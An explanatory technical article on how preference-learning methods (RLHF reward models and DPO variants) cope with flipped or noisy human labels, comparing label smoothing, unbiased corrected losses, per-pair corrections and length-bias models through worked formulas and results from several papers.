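An early allowance for errors appears in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). People compared clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random. A random clicking rate of 10% gives a flip rate of 5%, so the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first clip becomes

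0.05 + 0.9σ(Δ),

which never leaves the range from 5% to 95%. Their reason was that people make some mistakes however large the difference between the clips. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model treats a mistake on a very clear pair as almost impossible, so a single wrong label there pulls hard on the scores. If a label contradicts a reward gap of 5, ordinary training pushes the gap toward the label with a force of 0.99. The 10% allowance reduces that force to 0.11. For a contradicted gap of 1, the force only falls from 0.73 to 0.61.

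If the assumed flip rate is right and careful raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, training with enough labels recovers the true reward gaps, because the predictions already account for flips. But a correct label also has little effect on training when the reward model is confidently wrong.

### Smoothing and correcting the loss

Most later methods use DPO, which needs no separate reward model. DPO defines a response's reward as β log(π/π₀), where π and π₀ are the probabilities of that response under the current model and the model before training. It then uses the usual loss, ℓ(Δ) = −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the preferred response's reward minus the rejected response's reward. A change to ℓ therefore works for both reward models and DPO.

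Label smoothing replaces ℓ(Δ) with

(1 − α)ℓ(Δ) + αℓ(−Δ).

With α = 0.2, each label counts as 80% of a vote for the chosen response and 20% of a vote for the rejected one. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it:

((1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) − εℓ(−Δ)) / (1 − 2ε).

This corrected loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss the careful label would have given. To see why, suppose the careful label favors A, so that its loss is ℓ(Δ). With probability 1 − ε the label reaches the file unchanged, and the numerator is (1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) − εℓ(−Δ). With probability ε it arrives flipped, and the numerator is (1 − ε)ℓ(−Δ) − εℓ(Δ). The average numerator is

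(1 − ε)²ℓ(Δ) − ε(1 − ε)ℓ(−Δ) + ε(1 − ε)ℓ(−Δ) − ε²ℓ(Δ).

The two middle terms cancel, which leaves ((1 − ε)² − ε²)ℓ(Δ) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(Δ). Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives ℓ(Δ).

Both methods add a multiple of Δ to the ordinary loss. Since ℓ(−Δ) = ℓ(Δ) + Δ, smoothing adds αΔ, which penalizes large gaps, while the corrected loss subtracts εΔ/(1 − 2ε), which rewards them. The table compares the losses with α and ε both at 0.2. The middle columns show how strongly one label pushes on the gap when the current gap in favor of the labeled response is −2, 0, 2 or 4. The last column shows the gap learned with each loss from many labels when the true gap is 2 and 20% of the labels are flipped.

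| Loss | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Label smoothing | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 | −0.18 | 0.56 |
| Corrected loss | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 2 |
| Christiano's formula with ε = 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 2 |

Flips have already shrunk the gap from 2 to 0.99, and smoothing shrinks it again by as much as flipping another random 20% of the labels would. Chowdhury and colleagues criticize losses like the one in the last row because their average differs from the loss on careful labels. This difference doesn't move the minimum, so with a correct ε and plenty of data both methods find the true gap.

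Chowdhury and colleagues tested the corrected loss by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards, and the researchers flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with smoothing and 0.99 with the corrected loss, the same as with no flips. Smoothing helped when they used a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, where the respective averages were 0.78, 0.87 and 0.94.

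They also trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF with its original labels. The corrected loss improved the starting model's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for smoothing. Some of that gain may be unrelated to flipped labels, because the corrected loss pushes harder on every label, right or wrong, and so may have trained the model faster.

### Why smoothing can still help

A developer usually has one label per pair, not the unlimited labels that make smoothing look like a mistake. Even with ten labels for a pair with a true gap of 2, and a flip rate of 20%, the corrected loss has no minimum if eight or more labels favor the same response. Training then keeps widening the gap for as long as it runs. The better response gets eight or more labels 46% of the time. Ordinary training has this problem only when all ten labels agree, which happens about 4% of the time. With α =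 0.2, smoothing limits the learned gap to 1.39 in either direction.

A large model can memorize individual labels, including the flipped ones. Smoothing limits how far one memorized label can move the scores, which may improve the ranking even though it makes the gaps between scores too small.

The evidence on which method works better is mixed. In their UltraFeedback experiment, Luo and colleagues gave both the corrected loss and smoothing the true flip rate. Averaged over flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the win rate against a model trained on the original labels was 45.3% for the corrected loss, 40.7% for ordinary DPO and 36.8% for smoothing. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu and colleagues found the opposite order with a 1-billion-parameter model and flips that depended on the responses. With 10–40% of labels flipped, models trained with smoothing beat the starting model in 66–68% of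 comparisons, compared with 56–65% for ordinary DPO and 55–58% for the corrected loss. Smoothing is therefore better understood as a general guard against overconfidence, which may or may not suit a given dataset, than as a correction for flips.

### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

The corrected loss needs a value for ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives a rule of thumb that 5% to 20% covers most real annotation noise, but that range is too wide to determine ε. The table shows what a model trained with the corrected loss learns from many labels when the true flip rate is 20% but the developer assumes a different rate.

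| Assumed flip rate | True gap 1 | True gap 2 | True gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.32 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 1.30 | 1.83 |
| 15% | 0.84 | 1.56 | 2.35 |
| 20% | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 3.10 | No limit |
| 30% | 1.71 | No limit | No limit |

Guessing too low a flip rate leaves some of the shrinkage in place but still improves on no correction. Guessing too high is more dangerous. If the developer assumes 25% and only 21% of labels favor the worse response, the loss treats all of those labels as flips and widens the gap indefinitely.

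*DrEM* (2026), a paper on video recommendation, proves a more reassuring theorem about a similar loss. The loss removes more noise the closer the assumed rate is to the true one, and any assumed rate below one half is better than no correction. But the proof concerns the weight the loss gives to the correct order, and the table shows that the gaps can be far too large even when that weight has increased.

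Chowdhury and colleagues treat the flip rate ε as known in their proofs and tune it on held-out data in practice. For HH-RLHF they tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and 10% gave the best accuracy. The 10% figure is not an estimate of the dataset's flip rate, because it was the lowest value they tried and the held-out labels also contain flips.

With enough data, the ordinary loss on held-out labels is lowest when the model reproduces the label proportions, flips included, so tuning ε on that loss would favor ε = 0. Accuracy is a better guide because random flips in the test labels reduce every model's advantage over chance by the same factor, so the best model should still come first on average. However, accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it can't show whether the gaps between scores are the right size.

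Gold pairs offer a more direct estimate. If raters get 20% of 500 gold labels wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the flip rate ε runs from about 16.5% to 23.5%. For a true gap of 2, the learned gap could then be from 1.7 to 2.6. Since gold pairs tend to be easy, the flip rate on the rest of the data may be higher.

### If only a few labels are corrupt

A single ε also assumes that flips are equally likely on every pair. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) instead assume that most labels are sound and a few may be badly wrong. They give each pair its own correction δ, so that the probability of the recorded label becomes σ(Δ + δ), and add a penalty λ|δ| that keeps most corrections at zero.

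Training alternates between two steps. With the rewards fixed, the best correction is

δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − Δ, 0),

where Δ is the gap in favor of the labeled response. With the corrections fixed, the algorithm updates the rewards as usual. If λ is 0.6, a label gets a correction only when the current gap contradicts it by more than 0.41. A label contradicted by 4 points gets a correction of about 3.6, which lowers its force from 0.98 to 0.6. In effect, λ is the most that any label can push. The method weakens suspicious labels but never reverses them.

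Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned rewards approach the true ones if the number of corrupt labels grows more slowly than the dataset. For example, 100 of 10,000 labels might be corrupt, but only 1,000 of a million. Luo and colleagues object that the share of wrong labels in preference data does not shrink as the dataset grows. This is a good objection, because a rater who clicks without reading on a tenth of pairs will probably do so on a tenth of the next thousand.

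Bukharin and colleagues tested their method on simulated robot tasks with three kinds of label noise. One made labels less reliable, especially on close pairs, another gave the end of a clip too much weight, and the third flipped the labels on the clearest pairs. Their method did better than ordinary training in 26 of 27 settings, though the results often overlapped across repeated runs. The third kind was the most damaging. With a quarter of the labels flipped, a simulated cheetah trained with their method reached 21% of the return achieved with the true reward, compared with 9% for ordinary training.

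The language experiments are more relevant because they used human labels without added flips. Llama-2-7B's win rate over its starting point rose from 59.9% with ordinary DPO to 64.1% on HH-RLHF, and from 57.7% to 62.1% on Reddit summaries. Claude 3 Sonnet judged responses to 800 prompts for each task, so each gain is a little under two standard errors if the comparisons are independent. On the summaries, dropping pairs with small learned gaps and retraining did about as well (62.6%) but took twice the compute.

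The method gave a positive correction to 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs. These percentages are not flip rates, because the number of corrections depends on λ and on how confident the model becomes. Bukharin and colleagues infer that the summary data may be noisier. However, published agreement between people is lower for the dialogue data (63% for HH-RLHF) than for the summaries (72%), which suggests the opposite.

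### A flip probability for every pair

Xu and colleagues keep the formula for random flips but estimate a separate ε for each pair. Their flip model is a logistic regression that predicts ε from the average and the difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and learned rewards. After a warm-up that fits the flip model, the algorithm alternates between updating the flip model for some batches and the chatbot for others.

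For their tests, Xu and colleagues flipped every pair to which another logistic model assigned a probability above 80%. The table shows accuracy on unflipped test labels, first for ordinary DPO and then for their method. HH_Golden is a dataset related to HH-RLHF in which the chosen and rejected responses are easy to tell apart.

| Model and data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
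| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 68.2% → 73.1% | 58.6% → 69.8% | 51.9% → 70.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 98.9% → 99.6% | 83.5% → 98.1% | 58.6% → 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | Not tested | 73.9% → 78.8% | 65.0% → 78.9% |

These gains are very large, probably because the flips were so regular. Accuracy with 40% of labels flipped was almost as high as with none. A method designed to find such a rule can easily learn one that flips every pair beyond some threshold. Xu and colleagues made the task somewhat harder by giving the method only length as input. But a tired rater flips some long pairs and labels others correctly, and two tired raters may do so for different reasons.

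The test without added flips is the fairest guide to real data, and there the advantage was small. On UltraFeedback, the win rate was 66.9% with their method and 67.0% with ordinary DPO. The experiment also shows that assuming a uniform flip rate can hurt performance. When the rule flipped 40% of UltraFeedback labels, the loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, which makes that assumption, scored 47.7%, below both ordinary DPO and chance.

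### Weakening or reversing suspicious labels

*PORT* (2026) sorts the many noise-tolerant versions of DPO into smoothing, filtering and reweighting. Several recent versions test whether each label agrees with the model being trained. This can only work so well, because careful raters also disagree. Luo and colleagues prove that one label per pair isn't enough to detect a flip reliably unless the reward gap is large.

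Suppose a model is given the true gap between the two responses in each pair and the fact that 20% of labels are random flips. When a label favors the worse response, the probability that it was flipped is 40% for a gap of 1, 65% for a gap of 2 and 93% for a gap of 4. Reversing all such labels on pairs with a gap of 1 would spoil more labels than it corrected.

Discarding labels can also remove correct ones. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) proposes fitting the reward only to the best-fitting 1 − ε share of labels. If 100 careful raters split 73 to 27 without making any errors, and a developer discards the worst-fitting 20% of their labels, the split becomes 73 to 7 and the learned reward gap rises from 1 to 2.3.

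*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats each label as possibly correct, flipped or tied, and uses the current gap between the two responses to weight each possibility. These weights apply, respectively, to the ordinary DPO loss, its reverse, and a loss that pulls the gap toward zero. Training begins with ordinary DPO so that early guesses don't set the weights. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the method beat ordinary DPO in 60.5% of comparisons on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. In a separate test, removing the option of reversing labels lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%.

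When Luo and colleagues added known flips to the data, the method did not direct its corrections toward them. With 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped, the flipped pairs received the same percentages of the total correction, as would be expected by chance. The method still won about 54% of comparisons against DPO trained on unflipped labels, with or without the added flips. Its benefit may therefore come mostly from restraining overconfident training. Cho and colleagues report a better result on a different measure. In their test with 20% corruption, a flipped pair received a higher flip score than an unflipped one 73% of the time.

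Luo and colleagues' own method gives each label a weight between 1 (accept it) and 0 (reverse it), with ½ meaning no influence. A penalty keeps the weight at 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label. Flipped pairs received 26–51% of the correction, well above chance, but the method flagged only about 30% of the flips, along with 11–13% of the correct labels. Although it found more of the flips than Cho and colleagues' method, its average win rate of 54.1% was almost identical.

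Both methods use the model to judge which of its own training labels are flipped, so they risk reinforcing its mistakes. They start from ordinary training to reduce this risk, which is reasonable if that first model is roughly right. That assumption may fail when flips systematically favor long responses.

### A shortcut or a taste for length

To describe a bias toward length, a method has to let flips be more common in one direction. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) does this with two flip rates for each pair. Suppose a careful vote for the shorter response has a 20% chance of becoming a vote for the longer one, and the reverse never happens. If careful raters prefer the longer response with probability p, its share of the labels is

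p + 0.2(1 − p).

The labels show only this total. If the longer response wins 60% of them, careful raters may be evenly split while 20% of labels are chosen by length alone, or there may be no flips and 60% of careful raters may prefer the longer response. For every pair, replacing p with p + 0.2(1 − p) and setting the flip rates to zero leaves the probability of each label unchanged. A loss computed from the labels therefore has the same value under both explanations, and collecting more labels would not distinguish them.

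A method can choose between them only by adding an assumption, for instance that careful raters' preferences have a simple form. This may help little, as Luo and colleagues found in simulations where label flips depended on a feature irrelevant to the true preference. The weights learned by ordinary training were 34 degrees away from the true weights on average. The best noise-tolerant method reduced this to 32 degrees, while training on the correct labels reduced it to 9 degrees.

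*Learning Where It Matters* reports a similar problem on HH-RLHF. The researchers flipped labels to favor shorter responses and tested Dr. DPO, a method that guards against worst-case noise. With 20% or more of the labels flipped, Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO. The performance of their own method, which reduces the influence of pairs with fragile gaps, declined more gradually. That is an advantage, but giving fragile pairs less influence doesn't reveal whether raters like short answers.

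Asking raters for more than which response they prefer could help with some of these problems. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* proposes asking which of two preferences is stronger, which would help separate close pairs from clear ones. The researchers tested this with scores and judgments from language models, not with human raters. A rater who goes by length could still pick the pair with the bigger difference in length.

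Gold pairs in which the shorter response is clearly right can help distinguish a real taste for detail from choosing by length. A careful rater who likes detail should still reject a long answer that says to boil an egg for sixteen minutes. If raters choose the longer response in 20% of such pairs, and gold pairs of equal length show few other errors, then raters choose by length on about 20% of easy pairs. The developer can put that rate into the loss, although the rate on harder pairs may be higher.
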